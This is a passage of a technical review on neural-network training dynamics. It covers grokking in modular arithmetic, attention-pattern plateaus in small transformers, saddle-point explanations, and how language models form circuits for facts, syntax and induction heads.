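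Part of the contrast between the two networks comes from the loss. A target of 1 for one answer and 0 for the other 96 contains every frequency in equal strength, so leaving out one frequency changes the output by √(2/97), or 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. Cross-entropy has no such target, and when the team trained the simpler network with it, the output count fell to between 70 and 81. But the count was still about 120 just after onset, so the loss cannot be the whole explanation. Mehendale and Chopra attribute the rest to architecture. The transformer's neurons receive an input that the embedding and attention have already confined to a few directions, whereas the simpler network takes both numbers directly as input and spreads its first layer over most of the 48 available frequencies.

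### Capping the rank from the start

If narrowing caused generalisation, narrowing a matrix in advance should make the network generalise sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by replacing a weight matrix W with a product AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the product can use at most r directions.

Writing a matrix as a product changes how it trains, even when r is large enough not to limit the matrix's rank. Factorising alone brought onset forward from step 12,483 to step 1,667 in the simpler network, but delayed it in the transformer. A capped network should therefore be compared with a factorised network at full rank, with r = 128. The team trained five transformers at each setting.

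| Matrix | Cap | Runs that generalised | Mean onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons' input | none (r = 128) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| Neurons' input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| Neurons' input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Neurons' input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| Neurons' input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | none (r = 128) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
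| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

The finished solution needs about 13 directions of the neurons' input matrix and 8 of the embedding, so most of these caps were high enough to allow it. Even so, 15 of the 20 runs with a capped embedding failed. The details are noisy with five runs per setting, and a cap of 32 did worse than one of 24 for no obvious reason. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training, since the uncapped control took 18,050 steps on average and training stopped at 25,000. But the results give no evidence that low rank reliably helps.

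In the simpler network, onset came at step 4,133 with a cap of 32. This was a third as many steps as with an ordinary matrix, but two and a half times as many as with the factorised control. A comparison with the ordinary matrix alone would have made the cap look like a way to speed up grokking.

Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a sign of grokking, not its cause. The evidence is strong for the simpler network, because it generalised with its effective rank near the maximum. The evidence from capping the transformer is more limited, because a cap from the first step could do harm that natural narrowing would not. A network may need spare directions while it learns a solution, even if it can discard them later. The experiment did not test whether a transformer would still generalise if it were prevented from narrowing.

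DeMoss and colleagues, by contrast, reportedly induced grokking by adding a penalty on the entropy of the singular values, which is the logarithm of the effective rank. Mehendale and Chopra's penalty, on the sum of the singular values, delayed onset in the simpler network from step 12,700 to step 16,200. The penalties are not equivalent, because the sum also falls when a matrix merely shrinks, but the conflicting results remain unexplained.

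### Falling entropy as a proposed driver

Half a year before Mehendale and Chopra's paper, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) argued that a similar quantity does drive the delay. Truong and colleagues measured the activity just before the readout on 512 training pairs, found the directions along which it varied and computed each direction's share of the total variance. The entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value, is 1 if the activity varies equally in all 128 directions and 0 if it varies in only one.

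In ten transformers trained on addition modulo 97, the entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 by the time held-out accuracy reached 99%, equivalent to a fall from about 44 equally active directions to 19. Individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 at that point, so some generalised before reaching 0.609, although the abstract describes it as a critical threshold that every run crossed about 1,020 steps before generalising. The 1,020 steps are actually the time between the first entropy drop of more than 0.05 within five measurements and 99% accuracy. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, accuracy had already reached about 60% nearly 1,000 steps before it passed 95%, so a signal that appears 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy does not necessarily appear before accuracy starts to rise.

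To test whether the fall in entropy causes generalisation, the team tried to prevent it. At every training step, they replaced each example's activity with a mix of 90% its own and 10% another example's. This delayed the average onset of generalisation from step 14,360 to step 19,420. When they also rescaled the weights to follow the norm of the ordinary runs, 28 of 30 networks generalised, at step 22,664 on average. They take this as evidence that generalisation is driven mainly by the entropy rather than the weight norm.

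The control rules out a change in the norm as the explanation. The link to entropy is weaker. Mixing in an unrelated example multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. This keeps each direction's share of the variance the same, so it does not directly change the entropy. Mixing can affect the entropy only by changing how the network learns. It also contaminates the activity for one sum with the activity for another, which could slow learning by itself. Truong and colleagues list further side effects, such as altered gradients, and say they do not claim full causation.

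They also trained a simpler network, without attention, on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its held-out accuracy was still near zero after 80,000 steps, and its activity never lined up with the waves that the general solution uses. The team suspects that the network failed to generalise because it lacked attention, but Mehendale and Chopra's networks without attention generalised in all 45 runs across three tasks.

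One paper's effective rank describes a weight matrix, while the other's entropy describes the activity that the weights and inputs produce together. A matrix with 128 equally strong directions has an effective rank of 128, but if its inputs vary in only two directions, so will its outputs. The activity could therefore concentrate on the useful waves first, with weight decay removing the unused directions from the matrices afterwards. If so, the two sets of timings are compatible, and so are the results of the interventions. Narrowing the matrices failed to speed up generalisation, while disturbing the activity slowed generalisation down.

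### Training paths with few directions

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) saved the attention matrices of two-layer transformers every 100 training steps and found that a single direction in weight space accounted for 68–83% of the variance in their changes. This does not show that the matrices themselves were limited to a few directions, because repeatedly adding more of one fixed matrix moves the weights in a straight line whatever that matrix's rank.

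Xu then tested whether a network could generalise if it mostly kept to this path. From step 500 onwards, Xu weakened the part of each gradient that lay outside 16 main directions taken from an earlier run. Removing three quarters of that part delayed generalisation by 600 to 800 steps, while doing the same with 16 random directions changed the timing by fewer than 50 steps. Removing all of it stopped all 12 runs from generalising. But confining the network to 16 random directions, out of about 290,000, also prevented generalisation, so full removal is weak evidence about these particular directions, and partial removal is more informative. As with the rank caps, restricting a network in advance to the directions that dominate its eventual path did not help it generalise.

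### Early-warning signals and their false alarms

A measure could predict generalisation without causing it. Xu (2026) points out in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that a network with perfect training accuracy and poor held-out accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so. A useful signal has to distinguish these cases, so researchers need to test it both on networks that generalise and on networks that never do.

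Mehendale and Chopra ran this test on a measure of periodicity, which captures how closely each neuron's weights follow a single wave. They split the weights into waves, scaled the waves' squared strengths to add up to 1, then squared the resulting values and summed them. A pure wave scores 0.5 and random weights score 0.02 to 0.03. In the transformers, they applied the measure to the embedding, where it rose thousands of steps before onset in nearly every network that generalised, but it also rose in all seven that did not. In the simpler network, it raised a false alarm in all five runs with random labels, where there was no rule to learn.

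The clearest false alarms came from the random-label runs. The seven transformers had only failed to generalise within 25,000 steps, and held-out accuracy was rising slowly in some of them at the end, so an alarm there might have been very early rather than wrong. The team tried 63 combinations of measure, time window and threshold on the simpler network, and only one, based on gradient size, caught every run without a false alarm. One success in 63 attempts could easily be luck, and the team calls the result exploratory.

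Xu's signal comes from the curvature of the loss. Xu applied two training updates in one order, then in the other, and measured how far apart the resulting weights were. Without curvature, the order would make no difference. The gap began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90%, in all 12 runs that generalised. It also grew 30- to 50-fold on two harder operations for which held-out accuracy never passed 78%. In the successful runs the gap eventually grew 500-fold or more, but the two groups looked alike when the signal first appeared. Pushing the weights in the directions of this gap did not make the network generalise earlier in any of 27 runs.

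Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and raised an alarm when a simple linear model could no longer describe how these changed. The alarm caught four of the five runs that generalised, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also went off in six of the twelve that did not, so four of its ten alarms were right. A more sensitive setting caught all five runs but raised false alarms in eleven of the other twelve. On another set of random starts, the original setting caught no generalising runs.

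Other signals have had less demanding tests. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) divides the distance between the average activity for different answers by the spread of activity for the same answer. This ratio signalled generalisation an average of 950 steps ahead in eight runs, but Golwala did not measure its false-alarm rate. Two other runs failed to generalise within 20,000 steps, but Golwala had cut the learning rate to a tenth in both when the signal appeared, so they do not show whether the signal was wrong. The signal came 500 steps late when training used 40% of the pairs instead of 30%. When training stopped 200 steps after the signal, held-out accuracy ranged from 7% to 99%. The measure also requires labelled held-out examples, which can be used to track held-out loss directly.

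*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) included networks that failed to generalise, and reports that its measure separated them from those that succeeded 100 to 200 passes through the data before generalisation. But in the pooled runs, the measure's crossing of its critical value was visible only after the runs were aligned by when they generalised, which isn't known in advance.

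Truong and colleagues went further and predicted the time left until generalisation from the entropy H:

steps remaining ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

At an entropy of 0.709, the formula predicts generalisation in about 5,500 steps. The main reported error of about 4% applies to predictions made just before generalisation. For a single run, the reported uncertainty is about 6,000 steps in either direction, so the prediction at 0.709 does not rule out imminent generalisation. The researchers also fitted the formula only to runs that generalised, so it cannot predict that a network will never generalise.

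*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) makes the strictest comparison. It scored forecasts on 466 grokking runs and allowed false alarms in at most 5% of the runs that never generalised. On handwritten digits, a combination of measures predicted generalisation a median of 10,400 steps in advance, but it stopped working when Howe altered training so that the weight norm no longer tracked generalisation. On modular arithmetic, no method stayed within the false-alarm limit. Some of the networks that failed to generalise had developed the right structure but could not use it, and they showed more signs of progress than the successful networks did before they began to generalise. One spectral measure had seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the changes to the training procedure.

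## Moving-window sums: attention patterns form while the loss is stuck

The plateau that Gopalani and Hu studied comes before the model fits its training data, unlike the plateaus in modular addition, so there are no memorised answers to remove. Their small transformer first has to learn which positions in a sequence to read. It makes gradual progress on this while the loss is still flat, and changing the attention pattern during training makes the plateau shorter or longer.

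### The task and the network

Each sequence contains 16 random numbers from 1 to 16, followed by a separator. The network has to copy the first number and then give the sum of each pair of neighbours modulo 17. For example, the shorter sequence 3, 5, 16 would give the outputs 3, 8, 4, because 3 + 5 = 8 and 5 + 16 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17.

The transformer has one layer with a single attention head. At each position it holds an internal state, a list of numbers. When the network computes the output at position i, the head gives each position j up to i a weight Aᵢⱼ, multiplies each position's content by its weight, and adds the results to the state at i. The head's key and query matrices determine the weights, and its value and output matrices determine what content it passes on. To produce the 4 in the example, the head should put its weight on the 5 and the 16, and the neurons after it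 can then compute the sum.

Most transformers pass these weights through a softmax, so that they are positive and add up to 1. Gopalani and Hu left the softmax out because earlier work had argued that it causes plateaus by weakening the gradients. When they put it back, the plateau became longer.

There are 16¹⁶ (about 18 quintillion) possible inputs, and each training step used a new batch, so the network almost never saw the same sequence twice.

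The loss covers the whole sequence, including the random inputs, so it cannot reach zero. A network that does the task perfectly has a loss of about 1.3, and one that gets only the first output right and guesses the rest has a loss of about 2.6.

Learning half of the right attention pattern barely lowers the loss on this task. If the head reads the 16 but not the 5, the network can rule out only one of the 17 possible answers, because the missing number is never zero. This lowers the loss on this output from 2.83 to 2.77. As with sparse parity, almost all of the improvement comes from using all the relevant inputs at once.

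### Repeated outputs and nearly parallel states

During the plateau, the network quickly learned the first output, which only requires copying, but for the rest it mostly repeated the same output. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of outputs equal to the next one was small at the start of training and rose to about 80% within 50 steps. In the correct answers, neighbouring outputs match only about 6% of the time.

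The internal states also came to point in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for states that point the same way and 0 for states at right angles, rose to about 0.95 across all pairs of output positions, excluding the first position. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse. It appeared after the attention layer but not before it, and the states after attention also grew rapidly in size. This would happen if the head added nearly the same large vector at every position.

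Other tasks produced similar plateaus, with a different partial solution in each.

| Task | What the network does on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Running total of a sequence, modulo 17 | gets the first output right |
| Adding two numbers of up to four digits | gets the leading digit of the sum right (0 or 1) |
| Rearranging a sequence in a given order | outputs the right symbols in the wrong order |
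| Counting how often each symbol occurs | repeats one answer almost 100% of the time |

In the running-total task, neighbouring outputs always differ, and the network did not learn to give the same output twice in a row. It still used only a few distinct outputs, and the cosine similarity reached 0.8. Copying or reversing a sequence, where each output depends on a single input, produced only a very brief plateau. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani et al. (2024) had earlier found a comparable partial solution in a network that fills in missing entries of a matrix. The network first copied its input, gaps included, and later switched to predicting the missing entries.

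Repetition may be the easiest thing for a transformer to learn. When Gopalani and Hu trained the network to repeat the first input 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau, and the cosine similarity reached about 0.5 after a single training step.

### Attention improves before the loss falls

Gopalani and Hu's attention progress measure is the share of the head's attention that falls on the right positions:

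attention progress = Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over the correct pairs / Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs

The bars denote absolute values, which are needed because weights can be negative without a softmax. Suppose that, for the output 4 in the example, the head gives a weight of 0.4 to the 5 and −0.3 to the 16, and the absolute values of its other weights sum to 0.3. Its progress on this output is then 0.7.

During training, the measure rose from near 0 to near 0.8, more gradually than the loss fell. The internal changes began before the loss improved much. Between steps 50 and 150, attention progress rose noticeably and both the repetition and the collapse began to recede, while the loss barely decreased.

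This measure depends less on hindsight than the restricted loss in modular addition, because the correct positions can be worked out from the task without looking at a finished network. Hindsight did play a larger role in at least one other task, counting symbols, where they tracked only the first of two layers because its finished pattern was the most consistent and the easiest to interpret.

### Changing the attention pattern during training

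Gopalani and Hu used two interventions to test whether slow attention learning causes the plateau. In one, they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant for the rest of training. In the other, they froze some weights taken from a trained network and trained all the others from a random start.

| Change | Plateau | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | long | about 0.95 |
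| Correct attention × 10 from the first step | shorter | about 0.6 |
| Correct attention × 0.5 or × 0.2 from the first step | longer | high for longer |
| Trained embeddings, keys and queries | no significant plateau | about 0.45 |
| Trained embeddings and all attention matrices | no significant plateau | about 0.15 |
| Trained neurons | significant plateau | still collapses |
| Trained embeddings and readout | significant plateau | still collapses |

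Strengthening the correct attention also worked when it began at step 25, 50 or 75. The cosine similarity dropped immediately, and the network then converged sooner than usual. However, multiplying an attention weight by 10 also multiplies the gradient that trains it, so the speedup may come partly from the attention weights learning faster.

Freezing the trained attention weights avoids that problem because they no longer learn. With the right attention pattern in place, the neurons and the readout learned their part quickly. The runs with trained attention also used trained embeddings, so the runs with trained embeddings alone serve as a control, and those runs still had a plateau. Together, these results are strong evidence that learning the attention pattern is the bottleneck on this task.

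The comparison with trained neurons is somewhat less fair. The frozen neurons were trained on inputs encoded by the finished attention layer, so a new attention layer has to reproduce that encoding as well as find the right positions. The collapse may be only a symptom. Changing the attention changed the collapse, but Gopalani and Hu did not test whether preventing the collapse directly would shorten the plateau.

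### Longer sequences make the pattern harder to find

Gopalani and Hu leave open the question of why the attention pattern takes so long to learn. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for an answer using two other tasks in which the correct pattern is known.

In one task, the network receives 16 random bits and has to output 16 more, each determined by whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones, which amounts to 16 sparse parity problems at once. The total loss went through several plateaus separated by sharp drops, and a drop occurred when the network learned the three positions for one output bit. At one drop, two attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly both began to concentrate it on the correct bits. When researchers added a fixed bonus to the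 attention on the correct positions, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

The other task uses a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The required attention pattern is equally simple for any row length, but longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the attention bonus, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every length. Changing the number of possible update rules or cell values did not change the plateau's length. The plateau therefore seems to be the time the network takes to find the relevant cells among many irrelevant ones, rather than to learn what to do with them.

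### Early checkpoints of language models

To see whether the same signs appear outside small tasks, Gopalani and Hu tested public checkpoints of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo-2. They gave each checkpoint 100 school-level science questions, had it generate eight tokens (words or parts of words) per question, and compared the internal states behind those tokens. In four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average cosine similarity between these states was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the answers repeated one token, such as a line break. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and about 0.43 at step 600.

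These checks show that collapse and repetition also occur early in language model training, but they do not show that the loss plateaus. The team did not track or alter attention in these models, so the checks also do not show that slow attention learning causes the collapse.

Baherwani and colleagues tested the role of attention in Pythia more directly. On tasks such as continuing a repeated string of numbers, they found the first checkpoint that ranked the correct token highest. They then ran the previous checkpoint with the later one's attention patterns in up to 16 heads, leaving its other weights unchanged. This recovered most of the jump in the correct token's probability, so the earlier checkpoint could already do much of the rest of the computation.

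The team selected the heads that raised the probability most and tested them on the same prompt, which favours a positive result. The experiment also altered a saved model instead of a training run, so it does not show that learning these patterns sooner would have made the ability appear sooner. The models had at most 410 million weights, and the tasks were simple.

### Clustering heads in sparse modular addition

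In *Clustering Head*, Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) trained a small network on a related task. The network receives 12 numbers and has to add up only the first five, modulo 2 or 3. Each internal state is just two numbers, so the researchers could plot every state as a point on a plane and watch the points move during training.

The circuit they found has to make the network treat inputs alike if they differ only in the last seven numbers or in the order of the first five, since neither affects the answer. The ideal version, which they call a clustering head, attends only to the first five positions and treats them identically. Modulo 2, sequences beginning 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 then end up at the same point, because each has two ones in those positions. All sequences fall into six clusters, one for each possible number of ones from zero to five, and the neurons only have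 to assign an answer to each cluster.

The loss typically dropped twice. In one run, the states had no clear structure after 244 passes through the data but had formed clusters by pass 260, after the first drop. The second drop, at around 340 to 365 passes, came as the neurons learned to assign the correct answers to the clusters. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, the ICML 2026 version of this work, also reports learning in two stages.

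As in the moving-window results, the network learns to gather the right inputs before it learns to compute with them. But Odonnat and colleagues describe the weights before the first drop as wandering, as if trapped, until they all moved quickly, while Gopalani and Hu saw steady progress during the plateau. The difference may come from the methods. Odonnat and colleagues did not define a progress measure or intervene on the attention, and a small steady drift is hard to see in a plot of moving points.

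Their results also suggest that attention alone can be a misleading measure of progress. In many of their networks, attention still fell partly on irrelevant numbers at the end of training, but this was harmless because the value matrix gave those numbers nearly the same content. An attention progress measure would score such a circuit as incomplete even though it works.

### Plateaus as slow passage near saddle points

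Many theorists use saddle points to explain plateaus that come before fitting. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, as at the bottom of a valley, but the loss can still fall in at least one direction. Training slows near a saddle point because the gradient is small, and speeds up once the weights have moved far enough in a downward direction.

A network with only two weights, a and b, can produce a plateau. Suppose its output is ab, the correct output is 1, and the loss is (1 − ab)²/2. With very small training steps, a grows at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab). Neither weight can grow if both are zero, so a = b = 0 is a saddle point. If both start at 0.01, training proceeds as follows.

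| Training time | Each weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.500 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.490 |
| 3.5 | 0.31 | 0.406 |
| 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.126 |
| 5.8 | 0.96 | 0.004 |

In the first 2.3 units of time, the weights grow exponentially to ten times their starting size, but the loss falls by only 2% because the output is still tiny. The output takes about log(1/ε) units of time to reach one half, where ε is the starting size of the weights. Starting from 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles this time from 4.6 to 9.2.

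*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that attention has a similar problem. Moving attention from one token to another changes the output only if the embeddings and readout already treat those tokens differently. They don't when all weights start near zero, so the gradient on the attention weights vanishes and the embeddings and readout learn first. In the paper's simplified one-layer transformer, these soon reach a second saddle point, where the network predicts each token according to its overall frequency, regardless of the current token. The attention weights then grow exponentially from their small starting values, and the loss falls once they are large enough.

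This may explain why attention is slow. A network that makes the same prediction at every position also resembles the repetitive network in the moving-window task, although Chen and colleagues studied different data, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Their analysis assumes very small initial weights and very long sequences. Experiments on the artificial data and on two collections of ordinary text showed the stages they predicted.

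*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes such a landscape for a network that has to use information from its prompt. The paper's model reduces training to two numbers, the strength of a particular attention pattern in each of two layers, and assumes that all other weights adjust quickly. The loss is flat while both numbers are near zero and drops sharply when both are around 1.

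If the saddle-point account is right, networks that start closer to the saddle point should take longer to leave it. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) tested this on sequences in which each token depends on three groups of earlier positions, some more informative than others. In a network with three attention heads, all three first focused on the most informative group, at around step 60. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own. Smaller initial attention weights slowed this process. When those weights started at exactly zero, the heads were identical and received identical updates, so they never separated, and the network learned only the first group.

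*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports further evidence from a transformer that learns to predict line breaks by counting characters. During its sudden improvement, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss temporarily curved downward in some direction, as expected near a saddle point. Smaller initial weights delayed the improvement here too. The evidence from clustering heads is weaker. Their gradients peaked when the loss dropped and were smaller on the plateaus, but gradients are small in any flat region, whether or not some direction leads to lower loss.

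Proofs cover only simple cases. *On Multi-Stage Loss Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Chen, Luo and Wang, 2024) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights, the loss goes through a plateau, a descent and a much longer second plateau near an approximate critical point, where the gradient almost vanishes. The paper offers only experiments and informal reasoning to explain how the network leaves the second plateau. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls a proof covering all of training an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Gopalani and Hu object that existing results for transformers rely on assumptions such as extremely small initial weights. According to Barez and colleagues, the link between saddle points and the specialisation of attention heads is not yet fully established in realistic transformers.

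## Language models: circuits for facts, syntax and copying

In the moving-window task, the network had to learn which positions to read before it could learn what to do with them. A language model learning facts seems to have the same problem. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) showed that a small model's attention patterns improved during a long plateau. Two better-known circuits, for grammar and for copying, formed while the loss was falling.

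### Facts about invented people

Each training text was a short biography of an invented person with a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. A program wrote one sentence per attribute, using one of 25 templates, and put the six sentences in random order. In every sentence, the name and the kind of attribute came before the attribute itself. In a sentence like "Ana Lee Moss holds a degree in physics", the model can reliably predict the last word only if it has learned what Moss studied.

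No biography appeared twice in training, and the team tested the model on each person with templates absent from that person's training biographies. A good score therefore required learning facts about the person rather than memorizing a sentence. The model was a transformer with eight layers and 44 million weights, not counting its embeddings.

The model learned in three stages. It first learned which values each attribute can take, then its performance plateaued, and finally it learned which values belonged to which person.

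During the stall, the loss on the attributes, excluding the other words in the sentences, matched that of a model that knows nothing about individuals. Given the number of possible cities, employers, dates and other values in this dataset, that loss averages about 6.8 across the six attributes. This plateau occurs before the model fits the training data.

The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may be near a saddle point, or it may need several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. Doubling the number of people halves how often each one appears, so the near-proportional growth favours the second explanation.

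### Recall circuits form during the stall

Earlier studies suggest that trained models recall a fact about a person in three steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the person's name at the name's last token. Neurons then retrieve what the model has stored about the person, and a late attention layer carries the requested attribute to the position where the model produces it.

Zucchet and colleagues argue that the last step is the bottleneck. Training traces each error back through the network to the weights that contributed to it. Until the late attention layer reads the name, an error about someone's university leads back mostly to irrelevant words, so the model is slow to store anything about the person.

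To test this, the team trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those from one of the checkpoints on the same text. The new model still had to learn everything else. It learned faster with patterns from later checkpoints, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

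Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were the exception, performing worse than those of an untrained model. At those steps, the reference model was attending to the words that identify the kind of attribute. Those words help it learn which values are possible, but they draw attention away from the names. Attention to the names then rose throughout the plateau.

This is strong evidence that useful attention patterns form while the loss is flat and that learning is delayed without them, because the team changed training itself rather than a finished model. Reference models from within the plateau knew almost nothing about individuals, so their attention patterns could hardly have passed on the facts themselves. Individuals also appeared no more often in the altered runs. The rarity of individuals therefore seems to prolong the plateau mainly by making the circuit form more slowly.

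It is less certain which circuit was forming. The rise in attention to names is only correlational evidence. The circuit that gathers the parts of a name appeared within a few hundred steps, so it was probably not the bottleneck. Models with recurrent layers, which carry information along the text without attention, went through the same three stages. The underlying difficulty may therefore be connecting a name to a later answer, whatever mechanism the network uses.

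### Repetition shortens the plateau

If the same recall circuit works for everyone, a model could learn it from a few people who appear often and then use it for the rest. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the i-th person appear with probability proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 0 everyone is equally common, and with α = 1 the first person appears 100 times as often as the hundredth. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. Higher values made it longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

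After the plateau, uneven data slows learning about people who rarely appear. The team therefore trained the model on a subset of people first and on everyone equally afterwards. The model learned more this way than with either kind of fixed distribution, especially when there were many people. This result is hard to explain if the model has to overcome a separate delay for each person. Most of these experiments used only one random start per setting.

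### Grammatical attention forms while the loss falls

Some attention heads link words that are grammatically related, such as a verb and its object. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how this pattern forms in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it from three random starts on Wikipedia and books. At each checkpoint, they used the attention weights to guess which word each word depends on, and measured how often the guess was right.

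This score jumped at the start of a steep drop in the loss that spanned 20,000–30,000 steps of training, then levelled off while the loss kept dropping. Later in the same drop, the model abruptly improved on BLiMP, a test that pairs a grammatical sentence with a slightly different ungrammatical one. The attention pattern therefore formed before the grammatical ability, but during a steep drop in the loss rather than a plateau.

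To test whether the ability depended on the pattern, the team added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised attention between grammatically related words. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows.

| Attention between related words | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
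| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the pattern throughout training prevented both the jump in the pattern and the later jump in BLiMP accuracy, which is causal evidence that the ability depended on the pattern. But the penalised models still handled a good deal of grammar, scoring above the 50% expected from guessing on BLiMP. The penalty also discouraged heads from attending to related words for any other purpose. Among ordinary runs from different random starts, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with the model's abilities.

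The pattern can also hinder learning. Rewarding it helped early in training but left the model with a much higher loss. Penalising it for a short time gave a small advantage that faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that the pattern competes with another useful strategy, and that this other strategy caused the penalised models' early improvement at about step 6,000. Lifting the penalty during that improvement produced the worst models. When the team lifted it much later, grammatical attention never rose sharply as it usually does.

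### Induction heads form during a bump in the loss

An induction head copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely. This normally takes two attention heads in different layers. The first stores the previous token's identity at each token. The second uses this information to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and raises that token's probability.

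*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using long contexts. The team measured this by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. The difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there.

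The total loss was already falling, and it briefly fell faster, which made a small bump in the curve. The loss on individual tokens changed much more. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the loss fell sharply on the end of a repeated "Dursleys" but rose on the first "Mrs Potter", because the model now predicted another "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. An attention head chooses where to read by comparing a query from the current position with a key at each earlier one. The team mixed each key with the key before it:

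new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

The model learned a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With this change, one-layer models learned to use long contexts, which they otherwise barely did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Making the circuit easier to form therefore brought the improvement forward. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads also eliminated almost all of the benefit of context.

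The evidence is weaker for large models because the team had only 15 checkpoints and no ablations for them. They point out that some other change, such as learning to combine layers at all, could have produced both the induction heads and the better use of context.

Later experiments on small models support the causal link. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a simple model with 19 quantities, three of which together make up an induction head. Their growth drove the drop in the loss, and the head formed just as fast, or slightly faster, without the others. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a network had to pick the correct one of two labels in its context. It first chose between them at random, a partial solution like those in the moving-window experiments. The loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads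 formed. However, Barez and colleagues report that in controlled settings many heads develop this behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produces the sharp change.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that batch size and context length predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Repetition in the data matters here as it does for facts, since whether the heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second.

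Some early gains in language modelling do not depend on induction heads. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares an ordinary model with models that start from parts of an already trained one. When those parts came from a model that had learned English, the new model formed induction heads sooner than the ordinary model and gained an advantage of about 30% in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Most of this advantage disappeared once the ordinary model formed induction heads too. Another model that started from trained parts formed induction heads no earlier than the ordinary model, but it had an advantage of about 15% before any model had formed them.

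### Learning from context without copying

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing most of the incentive to copy. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one model, they left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had appeared together earlier in the context, which excluded 31.7% of tokens.

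In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads suddenly began to attend strongly to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In the altered model, only one head did, and the change took place gradually over 1,800 steps. At step 5,000, the altered model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, for which the team excluded the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%. The altered model therefore copied poorly because of which tokens the team excluded, rather than how many.

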